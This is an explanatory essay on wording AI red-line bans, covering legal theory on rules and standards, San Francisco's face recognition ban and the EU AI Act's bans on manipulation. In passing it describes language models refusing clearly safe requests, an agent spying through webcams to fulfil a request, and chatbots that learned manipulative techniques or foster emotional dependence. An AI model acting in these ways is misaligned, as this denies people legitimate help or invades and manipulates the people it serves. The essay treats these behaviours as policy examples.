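# Designing AI red-line prohibitions: how to ban harmful practices without banning legitimate ones

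## What a prohibition on an AI practice consists of and how it can miss its target

In AI law and politics, a red line is a rule that forbids an AI practice or behaviour outright, whatever its benefits in the individual case. San Francisco drew one when it barred its own departments from using face recognition. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general AI law, contains several, including a ban on social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them better or worse for it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, calls on governments to agree on international ones. Outright bans are much older than AI. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, cite two from American product law. The consumer safety regulator outlawed lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration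 has since banned powdered gloves.

The only way to comply with a red line is to stop the practice it bans, whereas most regulation of technology allows a practice under certain conditions. A licence lets a firm operate once an authority has approved it. A disclosure rule lets a shop put a chatbot on its website if it tells customers they are talking to a machine.

*Drawing the Line* (2026), an appeal to a UN meeting on AI by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms that are inherent in a system's purpose, where no safeguard is enough. It reserves red lines for the inherent harms. This test is hard to apply because few AI techniques have only one purpose. Voice-cloning software lets a swindler impersonate a pensioner's grandson on the phone, but it also lets a patient who is losing the ability to speak keep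 a version of his own voice. Drafters therefore usually have to word a ban so that it covers the harmful practice without covering lawful uses of the same technique.

A rule can also be worded as a ban without being one. "No one may clone a voice without the speaker's written consent" reads like a ban, but a company can clone as many voices as it has signed consents for. A rule sets a condition rather than a ban if the people bound by it can do something to make the practice lawful.

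### Forbidding a use and forbidding a behaviour

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of its council on AI contributed, sorts red lines into those that forbid people to use AI in certain ways and those that forbid AI systems to act in certain ways, whether or not a human asked for the action. Its example of a forbidden behaviour is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) spying through webcams to help fulfil a legitimate request. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, illustrates both categories with surveillance. A city that deploys AI for mass surveillance of public spaces crosses a line on use, while an agent that tracks the neighbours' movements for home security crosses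 a line on behaviour, even if the householder told it to.

The choice between a line on use and a line on behaviour determines who must do what, and when. A line on use binds the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority (EU law excludes purely personal use), and is enforced mainly by punishing violations afterwards. A line on behaviour describes what the system must not do, but because courts cannot fine a program, in practice it binds the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The OECD essay argues that providers should have to prove before release that their systems will not cross the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must. It also concedes that developers probably cannot prove this today for many systems that run on large language models.

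A line on behaviour can also stop much more lawful activity than a line on use with nearly the same wording. A court that judges a use can ask why the person did it, while software often has little more than the request to go on. The World Economic Forum's proposed line against advice on weapons of mass destruction has this problem, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A provider who must guarantee that a system never crosses such a line has a strong reason to make it refuse requests well short of the line. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that overly strict rules could have this effect, and cites a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused clearly safe requests that touched on a sensitive subject.

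### The parts of a prohibition

In an invented case, fraudsters phone people in the cloned voice of a relative and ask for money, and a legislature responds with one sentence: "No company may use an AI system to imitate the voice of a real person, on pain of a fine of up to 10,000 euros."

The sentence names a bound party (companies), an act (using a system to imitate), an object (an AI system and a real person's voice) and a penalty. It has no mental element, meaning a requirement about what a person must intend, know or be able to foresee in order to break the rule. It also requires no harm or particular context, and it has no exceptions. Its trigger, the set of facts that must all be present before it applies, is therefore only that a company uses an AI system to imitate a real person's voice. As a response to phone fraud, the rule is both too narrow and too broad. It misses the typical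 swindler, who is not a company, and it bans a film studio from using AI to dub a consenting actress into Spanish in her own voice.

Changing one element at a time shifts the coverage, and nearly every change has a price.

| Element | Change to the wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bound party | "No person" replaces "no company" | Reaches the lone swindler, and the teenager who makes a birthday greeting in a footballer's voice |
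| Act | "Sell" replaces "use" | Reaches the toolmaker before anyone makes a call, but frees the swindler who already has the tool |
| Object | "Any technical means" replaces "an AI system" | Reaches fraud with spliced recordings, and ordinary sound editing too |
| Mental element | Add "with intent to deceive the listener" | Frees the dubbing studio and open parody, but a prosecutor must now prove what the caller meant |
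| Harm or context | Add "in a telephone call that causes a financial loss" | Frees film and radio, but also the swindler whose victim hangs up in time |
| Exception | Add "unless the speaker has agreed in writing" | Frees the studio and the patient, but not the satirist, since few politicians will sign |
| Penalty | Prison replaces the fine | Leaves the coverage as it was, but careful people keep further away from its edge |

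The mental element causes the most trouble when a ban applies to providers. Suppose a law bans the sale of voice-cloning tools for fraud. If the ban depends on a tool's intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and presents it, the ban will reach almost nobody, because sellers don't market their tools for fraud. If it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, a use the provider did not intend but should have expected, it will reach every voice-cloning tool on the market, because any provider can expect a few buyers to commit fraud. One solution is a safe harbour, which protects providers from liability if they take specified steps. For example, the law might protect a provider whose tool clones a voice only after the speaker has read aloud a randomly chosen sentence.

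With enough adjustments, the ban can fit its purpose closely by prohibiting anyone from using an AI system to imitate a real person's voice with intent to make a listener believe that person is speaking and so obtain money. But this is almost the same as the existing crime of fraud. A ban on an AI practice is worth adding if it covers something existing law does not, such as preparation, supply or cases where intent is hard to prove, and these additions are also where it is most likely to affect innocent people.

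### Why every rule misfires somewhere

Legal philosophers have debated such failures since 1958, mostly using an example from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is open to dispute. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", where somebody has to make a decision that the word's meaning does not settle.

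The penumbra makes a rule vague for the people who must obey it, because they cannot tell in advance whether it covers their conduct. The voice ban is vague in many cases, such as when a synthetic voice resembles a famous actor's without copying it and may or may not be an imitation. Better definitions help reduce this vagueness. The OECD essay recommends marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible.

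A prohibition is over-inclusive when it reaches conduct that does not cause the harm it was written to prevent. Sharper definitions do not solve this problem, which Lon Fuller raised against Hart. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells two of Fuller's examples. In the first, a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer thinks this example is slightly unlucky, since one can quibble over whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. He prefers the second, in which a station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. Applying the rule to this passenger would be silly, but a sharper definition of sleep would not prevent it, because the passenger is clearly asleep.

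Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why careful drafting cannot remove the problem. A rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the belief that younger people tend to drive irresponsibly, which is true only on the whole. The rule is over-inclusive because some fifteen-year-olds would drive well. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it fails to reach some of the conduct that causes the harm, because some adults drive badly. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. Even a rule that fits its justification perfectly when enacted can go wrong later, in circumstances that nobody imagined or could have imagined, and for a rule about AI this may happen as soon as the following year.

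Schauer argues that a rule officials can set aside whenever it gives the wrong result is only a rule of thumb. A full rule is entrenched, meaning that it gives people a reason to follow it even in those cases. A red line holds whatever the benefits in the individual case, which makes it about as entrenched as a rule can be, so anyone who wants one has to knowingly accept some wrong results. DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's work that rules are not defective just because they are over- or under-inclusive; each awkward case raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

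Courts sometimes exempt people from a law that is too broad. In 1868 the United States Supreme Court held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. Courts are probably less willing to extend a law to cases its wording leaves out. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite a ban on dogs seems to take less authority than stretching "dogs" to cover bears and pigs, though he adds that this intuition depends on which kind of official error one fears more. If judges share the intuition, drafters can expect them to be more willing to correct a ban that is too wide than one that is too narrow.

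Help from a court comes late, however, and many people will not wait for it. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear a rule might cover it. Kaplow (1997) writes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that when it is expensive to find out whether the law allows something, people who stand to gain much from it go ahead anyway or pay for advice, while people who stand to gain little drop it. Under a vague voice ban, for example, a film studio would hire a lawyer, while an amateur satirist would delete the sketch. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked laws against election deepfakes (deceptive AI-made media about candidates) in Hawaii and California, reasoning that the laws' breadth could chill parody and satire.

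The people whom the legislature meant to stop also react. In displacement, they move the banned practice to another tool, actor or place that the ban does not reach. Swindlers who can no longer buy voice clones at home may download a foreign program, hire a human mimic or send text messages. Under-inclusion is a gap in the text from the first day, and displacement occurs when the ban pushes people to use that gap. Kaplow notes the same effect in tax law, where greater precision can make a rule easier to evade because people can see exactly how to avoid it.

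### Precise rules and open standards

That last point tempts drafters to ban something loosely defined, such as "harmful imitation of voices", and let the courts work out the rest. Lawyers call such a provision a standard, and use "rule" in its narrower sense for a provision whose content is settled beforehand. In Kaplow's example of water pollution, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide, after the spill, which ones are hazardous.

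*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must study the regulated substances in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who contemplates an act must guess how a court will judge it, and the court must then do the study itself. The legislature pays to write a rule once, but the savings recur each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit common activities, and standards suit rare and varied ones. For example, a rule on a widely used solvent spares thousands of dry cleaners from each having to investigate its toxicity.

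What that leaves out is age. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, an early economic treatment of the subject, linked detail to obsolescence: the more specific a rule, the faster changes in the world overtake it. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, build the point into a small model. Somewhat simplified, the legislature chooses a level of detail *s* to make this quantity as large as possible:

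*N* × *V*(*s*, *ω*) − *F*(*s*) − *N* × *C*(*s*)

Here *N* is how often people apply the law, *V* its value each time, *F* the one-off cost of writing it, *C* the cost of deciding each case, and *ω* (omega) the speed at which the law goes out of date. More detail raises *V* and *F* and lowers *C*. Detail is worth adding until the cost of writing more equals the benefit over all *N* applications. A law should therefore be more detailed if people apply it often, and less detailed if it goes out of date quickly, because detail that will soon be wrong adds less value.

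AI practices tend to be both frequent and fast-changing, and Fon and Parisi's model gives no general answer about how detailed a law should be when frequency (*N*) and the rate of change (*ω*) rise together. Much then depends on how easily the legislature can amend the law. Kaplow points out that tax codes are highly detailed and that legislatures revise them often, so precision is practical where revision is easy. Where revision is difficult, less detail is better under Fon and Parisi's model. This is a problem for international red lines, because treaties are hard to amend and campaigners want definitions precise enough to test a system against.

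The two labels also oversimplify the choice. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three rules for when airline pilots must retire. The first grounds every pilot at sixty, the second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and the third grounds pilots according to tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. Diver judges the rules on transparency (whether the words have a settled meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them without great effort) and congruence (whether they produce the results the policymaker wants). The age limit is perfectly transparent, but age is only a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the harm, so the rule grounds many good pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems faithful to the aim, but people will disagree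 about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply.

Exceptions do not remove the trade-off, because an exception also has to be drafted and can fail in all the ways the original rule can. If the age limit is too harsh, the rule can exempt robust pilots in their sixties, but then somebody has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. Diver's mock alternative, the ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but has little to do with flying. Otherwise, the drafter has to go back to the tables.

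### What the errors cost

Any wording will miss some harmful uses or ban some legitimate ones, so a legislature has to decide which mistakes it prefers to accept. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people in one country clone voices 1,000,000 times a year. If 1% of these uses are harmful, there are 10,000 harmful uses and 990,000 legitimate ones. A broad ban would stop 95% of the harmful uses and 40% of the legitimate ones, while a narrow ban would stop 70% of the harmful uses and 1% of the legitimate ones. Suppose also that a legitimate use is worth 50 euros on average.

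| | Broad ban | Narrow ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses stopped | 9,500 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| Legitimate uses stopped | 396,000 | 9,900 | 386,100 |
| Value of legitimate uses lost (euros) | 19,800,000 | 495,000 | 19,305,000 |

Replacing the narrow ban with the broad one prevents 2,500 more harmful uses and costs 19,305,000 euros in lost legitimate uses. That is 7,722 euros per harmful use prevented, so the broad ban is the better choice only if a harmful use does more damage than that.

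The broad ban should be judged against the narrow ban. It is better than no ban once a harmful use costs more than about 2,084 euros (19,800,000 divided by 9,500). At 5,000 euros per harmful use, for example, the broad ban yields a net gain of 27.7 million euros, and its sponsors can truthfully say that it does more good than harm, but the narrow ban yields 34.5 million.

The result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The threshold equals the value of a legitimate use, times the number of legitimate uses per harmful one, times the extra share of legitimate uses that the broad ban stops divided by the extra share of harmful uses it stops: 50 × 99 × (0.39 ÷ 0.25) = 7,722 euros. If 10% of uses were harmful, there would be 9 legitimate uses per harmful one instead of 99, and the threshold would fall to 702 euros. If 0.1% were harmful, it would rise to almost 78,000 euros. Displacement also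 raises the threshold, which would double if fraudsters committed half of the 2,500 additional frauds by another route.

Nobody drafting a real ban has numbers this reliable. The threshold drops to about 5,500 euros if the narrow ban stops 60% of harmful uses instead of 70%, and rises to nearly 12,900 euros if it stops 80%. An error of ten percentage points is modest for a guess about how people will respond to a law that does not exist yet.

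The method is even harder to apply to irreversible harm. If a harmful use has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a 10-billion-euro disaster, that adds 10,000 euros to the expected cost of each such use. This is enough by itself to make the broad ban the better choice, but nobody has a good way to measure so small a chance of something that has never happened. Money cannot repair some losses, which is why *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* holds that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that ends in a permanent loss of human control over AI.

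The arithmetic also leaves out rights. It lets many small conveniences outweigh a grave wrong to one person, which many people would reject on principle, and silencing a satirist counts only as a loss of 50 euros. Taking rights seriously can therefore support a wider or a narrower ban, depending on whose rights the practice and the ban affect.

### The case for banning outright

The drafting problems discussed so far seem to favour narrow bans with carefully built exceptions. There is also a reasonable case against such bans, based on how people behave once a rule has exceptions.

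An absolute ban is hard to erode. In a footnote, Schauer notes that someone might believe all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers, and still want the law to forbid all torture because more people will then comply with the ban on torturing anyone else. If interrogators may torture torturers, they will classify too many of their prisoners as torturers. People could misuse an exception for "security research" in a voice ban in the same way. A drafter who leaves out such exceptions deliberately makes the ban over-inclusive in order to deny everyone an excuse.

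It is also easy to apply, because an inspector who finds the forbidden software on a company's computers need not investigate what it was for. Clarity saves money for people outside the ban too, and Kaplow argues that when guidance is easy to get, the law deters fewer of them from conduct that is in fact unobjectionable. So a wide ban with a clear boundary may deter less permitted activity than a narrow ban with a vague one, even though it forbids more.

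The public can also understand a ban like "no cloned voices", and customers, employees and journalists can recognise a breach without a lawyer. The World Economic Forum asks that a red line be clear, that breaches be obviously unacceptable, and that the line apply across contexts, places and times. It admits that some of its own candidates fall short, such as defamation, where the law has grey areas and differs between countries. An absolute ban can still be unclear. Diver's example is "immorality is prohibited", which allows no exceptions but gives people no fair warning of what it forbids.

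A broad ban with these advantages blocks the least legitimate activity when the practice it forbids has hardly any lawful use. If the broad voice ban stopped 2% of legitimate uses instead of 40%, with the other figures unchanged, it would be better than the narrow ban whenever a harmful use did more than 198 euros of damage.

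## San Francisco's ban on government face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The ban is one subsection of a longer law on surveillance equipment, now chapter 19B of the city's Administrative Code. The law lets departments use most surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, if the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, has approved a written policy for them, but no policy can make a department's use of face recognition lawful. The Board justified the ban by saying that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits".

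The final text of the ban, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), defines face recognition technology as "an automated or semi-automated process" that helps in "identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. It forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it, but does not bind shops or residents. Federally regulated parts of the airport and port are exempt, and the District Attorney and the Sheriff can exempt their investigative work from the law by certifying that compliance would obstruct it. The ban on the technology itself applies regardless of a department's intent or knowledge. A department that inadvertently receives a face recognition result does not violate the ban if it did not ask for the result and logs it in its annual surveillance report.

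### Why city iPhones broke the law

The law gave departments 60 days to list the surveillance technology they already had. They found a good deal of face recognition, much of it on employees' phones. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) quotes a Wired report in which Lee Hepner, a supervisor's aide, explained that city-issued iPhones with Face ID were now illegal even if the feature was off.

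Face ID unlocks a phone by comparing the face in front of the camera with a stored record of the owner's face. That is an automated process for verifying an individual, so it meets the ban's definition of face recognition. A department that buys such a phone obtains the technology, and a department that leaves the phone with an employee retains it. Switching Face ID off ends the use, but use is only one of the four forbidden acts, and the other three don't depend on whether the phone has ever scanned a face.

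The chapter's exemption for phones does not apply to the face recognition ban. It excludes "personal communication devices" from the definition of surveillance technology, so departments don't have to write a policy for every handset. But the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter and uses a separately defined term, face recognition technology, which has no list of exemptions. A department also could not excuse acquiring Face ID as an accident, because the allowance for accidents covers only information.

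The Board feared continuous government monitoring, and a phone that recognises only its owner adds almost nothing to such monitoring. The ban was over-inclusive because it covered having the technology, even if nobody used it to identify people. The problem was foreseeable, because Apple had sold phones with Face ID since 2017. The sponsor, Aaron Peskin, did expect amendments as policy evolved, Fortune (2019) reported on the day of the first vote.

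The mistake also exposed the city to lawsuits. Under the 2019 text, anyone could sue over any violation after giving 30 days' notice, and a winning plaintiff recovered legal fees. If a phone violated the ban, the only sure way to correct the violation was to get rid of the phone.

### The December 2019 amendment

Deleting a word or two from the ban would have made the phones lawful. Without "obtain" and "retain", the city could have had phones with Face ID turned off, but the police could also have installed a complete face-search system as long as they didn't use it. Without "verifying", the ban would still have covered systems that pick an unknown person out of a crowd, but not those that check a claimed identity. Employees could then have unlocked their phones by face, but a city office could also have required a face scan from everyone applying for a benefit.

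The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) kept all these words but added exceptions. One covers devices a department already has, and another covers new purchases. All eleven supervisors approved it that December.

| | Keeping a device | Buying a device |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the feature | The manufacturer installed it as standard | The same, in a written finding by the city's purchaser |
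| Need | The other functions are necessary for essential city work | The same, in the purchaser's finding |
| Purpose | The department did not acquire the device for face recognition | The same, in a written finding by the department |
| Lack of an alternative | Nobody can delete the feature | The product is unavailable without the feature, in the purchaser's finding |
| Approval by the Board | Not a condition | Necessary if the product counts as surveillance technology |

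A department that has such devices must certify compliance every year and post the certificate on its website, along with any purchase findings. Using the feature is still banned, so employees have to type passcodes, as Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reports. The ban is still strictly over-inclusive, since unlocking one's own phone monitors nobody, but typing a passcode takes only a second or two.

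The original law made a complainant wait 30 days before suing but did not explicitly say that a correction within that time would prevent a lawsuit. Since the amendment, a person can sue only over a violation that affects them and that the department has failed to correct within 30 days of notice. Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Fine Tunes Facial Recognition Policy* (2019) calls this a safe harbour.

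A cure period works well for a continuing violation, such as a missing policy or a phone with the wrong software, but badly for an act that is already over. An officer who has a suspect's photograph run through a face database completes the violation in minutes, and the ordinance does not define what would correct it. If deleting the result and reprimanding the officer are enough, the city can escape a suit over almost any single search.

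### Whether the exception admits surveillance equipment

Some security cameras and video software, like phones, come with face recognition built in. A police department could therefore buy a camera network, giving video as the reason, sign the findings, and own a face recognition system that it could turn on by changing one setting.

The amendment's last condition addresses this. A street camera counts as surveillance technology, so in addition to the paperwork, the department must get the Board to approve a policy for it after a public hearing. Phones and office computers are exempt from that requirement and need only the paperwork, though the same exemption did not protect phones from the original ban. Switching on the face recognition feature is unlawful in either case.

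The Board's public vote was a better screen for surveillance purchases in 2019 than it is now. It never fully covered equipment that departments already owned, because the exception for keeping a device has no approval step. Another part of the chapter requires policies for old surveillance equipment, but the San Francisco Controller's Office's audit *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found 31 technologies from before the law that still had none, 22 of them owned by the police. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the rules for the police. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, the police may acquire a surveillance tool and use it for up to a year before submitting a policy, and may keep using it after that unless the Board rejects the policy, so the vote can come long after the purchase.

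### How other cities worded their bans

Brookline, Massachusetts, passed its ban on 11 December 2019, according to the digital-rights group EFF, one day after San Francisco's supervisors first approved their amendment. Brookline exempted personal devices. This exemption is much shorter than San Francisco's table of conditions, and an employee can apply it without a written finding. But because it depends on the type of device, it doesn't cover a printer or a laptop with an unwanted camera feature unless those also count as personal. Anyone who copies it also has to decide whether a phone that the town owns and an employee carries is "personal".

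Cambridge, also in Massachusetts, followed in January 2020. According to The Harvard Crimson, its measure forbids departments to access or use face recognition and the information it produces. If that summary is accurate, Cambridge dealt with the phone problem by not banning possession, and accepted that a department might own a system it may not access or use.

Austin, Texas, adopted a similar rule in June 2020. Its resolution forbids city employees to use the technology or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to stop their police from using face recognition, according to a trade association count cited in the Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024).

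### Searches by other agencies

The problem with the phones was embarrassing but easy to fix. Stopping the police from getting face recognition results from someone else has been harder.

The first known case came to light in September 2020. San Francisco police had circulated a bulletin with a surveillance-camera picture of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. Staff at the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), through which police agencies in the region share information, ran the picture through face recognition and sent back the result. The department said it had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. It did have close ties to NCRIC, however. EFF, which fought the department for records of the case, pointed out that San Francisco's police chief chaired the centre's executive board and that the department had two investigators assigned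 there.

In later cases, the police explicitly asked outside agencies to run searches. MacMillan found that they had requested at least five since the ban, by the department's own account to the Board. Two officers made the requests in 2020 and 2021, to an intelligence-sharing centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City, while looking for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None of the searches produced a match. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations.

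Five or six searches in about four years is few for a large police force, which suggests that the ban suppressed most of the practice. But the figure comes from the department itself and leaves out results that arrived without a request. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that officers commonly sent out "be on the lookout" fliers and let other agencies run face recognition on them without being asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In Austin, where MacMillan worked from emails as well as official statements, the police received at least 13 results from the suburb of Leander. They had clearly asked for six of them, but the emails did not show whether anyone had asked for the other seven.

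The flier route is hard to close because of the allowance for inadvertent receipt. Without that allowance, a detective would break the law by opening an email from NCRIC. But it also lets a department send a suspect's picture to agencies that it knows use face recognition, ask only for help in finding him, and log whatever comes back. Whether such a bulletin "solicits" a face recognition result is a borderline question, in what Hart called the penumbra of a rule. A stricter rule could let the department receive an unrequested result but forbid it to act on one. Detectives would then have to ignore the name of a possible murderer, and the rule would be hard to enforce because they could always attribute the lead to something else.

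The December 2019 amendment may also have weakened the text on this point. It limited both the ban on face recognition and the clause about information to "City-issued" software, products or devices. Under a literal reading, the ban does not cover a match from NCRIC's computers, even one an officer requested, because the match is not information from city-issued software. The police have not taken this view, and their spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance. The literal reading also fits poorly with the allowance for inadvertent receipt, because it would leave little to excuse. Still, a city defending itself in court could raise the argument, and adding "or at its request" would have ruled it out.

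The law had some gaps from the start. The Controller's audit lists face recognition software among the exempt technologies of both the District Attorney and the Sheriff, who between them have 48 exempt surveillance technologies. The Board had little choice, since California law bars cities from obstructing county prosecutors and sheriffs. As a result, one local law enforcement agency may run searches that are forbidden to another.

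### Enforcement and later changes

According to MacMillan, the department faced no consequences from the city for the searches. An earlier draft of the ordinance made some knowing violations a misdemeanour, but the Board removed that clause before passing it. The clause would not have applied to these officers anyway, because it covered only the use of city-owned surveillance technology. The remaining remedy is a civil suit for a court order, and Secure Justice, a watchdog group, brought one in July 2024. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, the suit alleges that the police outsourced face recognition searches and that the city failed to correct the problem after being notified.

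Every revision has left the ban in place, with one possible exception. Proposition E exempts police drones in vehicle pursuits from the chapter, and the Controller's Office interprets this exemption as covering face recognition on the drones' video. The code is less clear, because the ban still applies notwithstanding the chapter's other provisions, which include the drone exemption.

The means of detecting violations have changed more. The five searches became public through the police department's annual surveillance report. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) made these reports due every two years, but also required them to give the date and place of each policy violation and summarise complaints about face recognition results. In July 2026 the Board voted 7–4 for a 362-page clean-up of the city's codes that cut audits of surveillance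 technology from every year to every five years (Mission Local, 2026). Supervisor Matt Dorsey has separately proposed ending legal fee awards to people who win suits under the law. EFF objects that this would leave agencies with no financial reason to obey the law.

### What a ban on an object can and cannot do

A ban defined by a technology is easy to check. Departments discovered the unlawful iPhones by listing what they owned, and the same kind of inventory would reveal a face-search server at police headquarters. Such a ban also takes effect early, because a department that has no system cannot switch one on under pressure during an investigation.

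But an inventory could not have revealed the requests to Daly City, because the equipment belonged to someone else. A ban on a technology covers every product that contains it, but does not prevent the harm when another agency does the work. The EU's limits on live face recognition apply to what the police do in public places. This leaves out phones that unlock by face recognition, but an inspector has to find out how officers used a system.

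San Francisco's experience supports writing two prohibitions instead of one. The first would forbid departments to acquire or keep systems for the purpose of recognising faces. It would not cover phones that unlock by face recognition, so the city would not need a list of conditions for exempting them. The second would forbid departments to identify anyone by face recognition, on their own computers or anyone else's, or to ask others to do so. Austin's wording was already close to the second, and its officers still emailed police in Leander to request searches, so a city that adopts this wording also needs someone outside the police to read the requests its officers send.

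## The EU's bans on manipulation, social scoring and crime prediction

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices, whereas San Francisco banned a technology and then had to write exceptions for phones that contained it. Under Article 5, whether a system is lawful depends on what it does to people or what people use it for, so each ban sets several conditions and covers only practices that meet all of them.

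The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contained eight bans when it passed. Points (a) to (d) of Article 5(1) forbid manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime. The other four bans concern faces and other biometric data. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later added bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

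### Acts, fines and dates

Points (a) to (d) apply to anyone who places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define all three acts broadly. A company places a system on the market when it first offers it commercially in the EU, even free of charge or over the internet. A tax office that builds scoring software for itself puts it into service. Use includes misuse, so a deployer can break a ban by using a system in a way that the provider's terms forbid.

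The Act does not apply to military and national security systems, to research before a product's release, or to people who use AI for purely personal reasons. The Commission does not regard crime as purely personal, so Article 5 applies even to someone acting alone who uses a voice-cloning program to commit fraud.

A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could have to pay 140 million. But each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined. This weakens the bans on social scoring and crime prediction in particular, because the most likely offenders are welfare offices, tax authorities and police forces.

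The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. But they are still the best evidence of how authorities will apply it, because they give dozens of examples of what each ban does and doesn't cover. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but sources differ on when authorities could start enforcing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. Both dates have a basis in the Act. Its rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, also the deadline for member states to name their enforcement authorities. The chapter on how those authorities investigate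 and intervene took effect a year later.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission cannot change the list itself and can only propose a new law to do so. It delivered the first assessment in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people

Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. An authority has to establish all of this, along with a plausible causal link between the technique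 and the harm.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to cover manipulation that nobody planned. A chatbot can qualify as purposefully manipulative if it learned manipulative techniques in training, whatever its provider intended. But a system does not qualify if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. The Commission is similarly lenient towards chatbots that sometimes invent facts, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. These precautions work like a safe harbour, but no fixed list of steps guarantees protection.

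The requirement of distorted behaviour separates manipulation from lawful persuasion. The Commission's examples treat it as persuasion when a service openly recommends products based on preferences the customer can control. A seller manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Consent can also make a technique lawful, as when a language learner knowingly agrees to lessons with subliminal cues.

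Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Factors that determine whether harm is significant include how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally don't qualify. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. A wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into hard exercise without rest or water breaks the manipulation ban if heart attacks are a reasonably likely result, even if its provider meant well.

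This threshold excludes a good deal of manipulation. The Commission counts the number of victims as a factor, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. An app that tricks a million people into paying two euros each therefore probably falls outside the ban. A system that deceives a voter into switching parties may fall outside it too, since it harms neither his health nor his finances.

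The threshold is also hard to apply in advance. In the Commission's examples, a human-like companion chatbot may be in breach if it makes users emotionally dependent, but is lawful if it makes them more engaged without unhealthy attachment. The two products could have identical code at launch, and the provider might learn which one it had built only from the effects on users.

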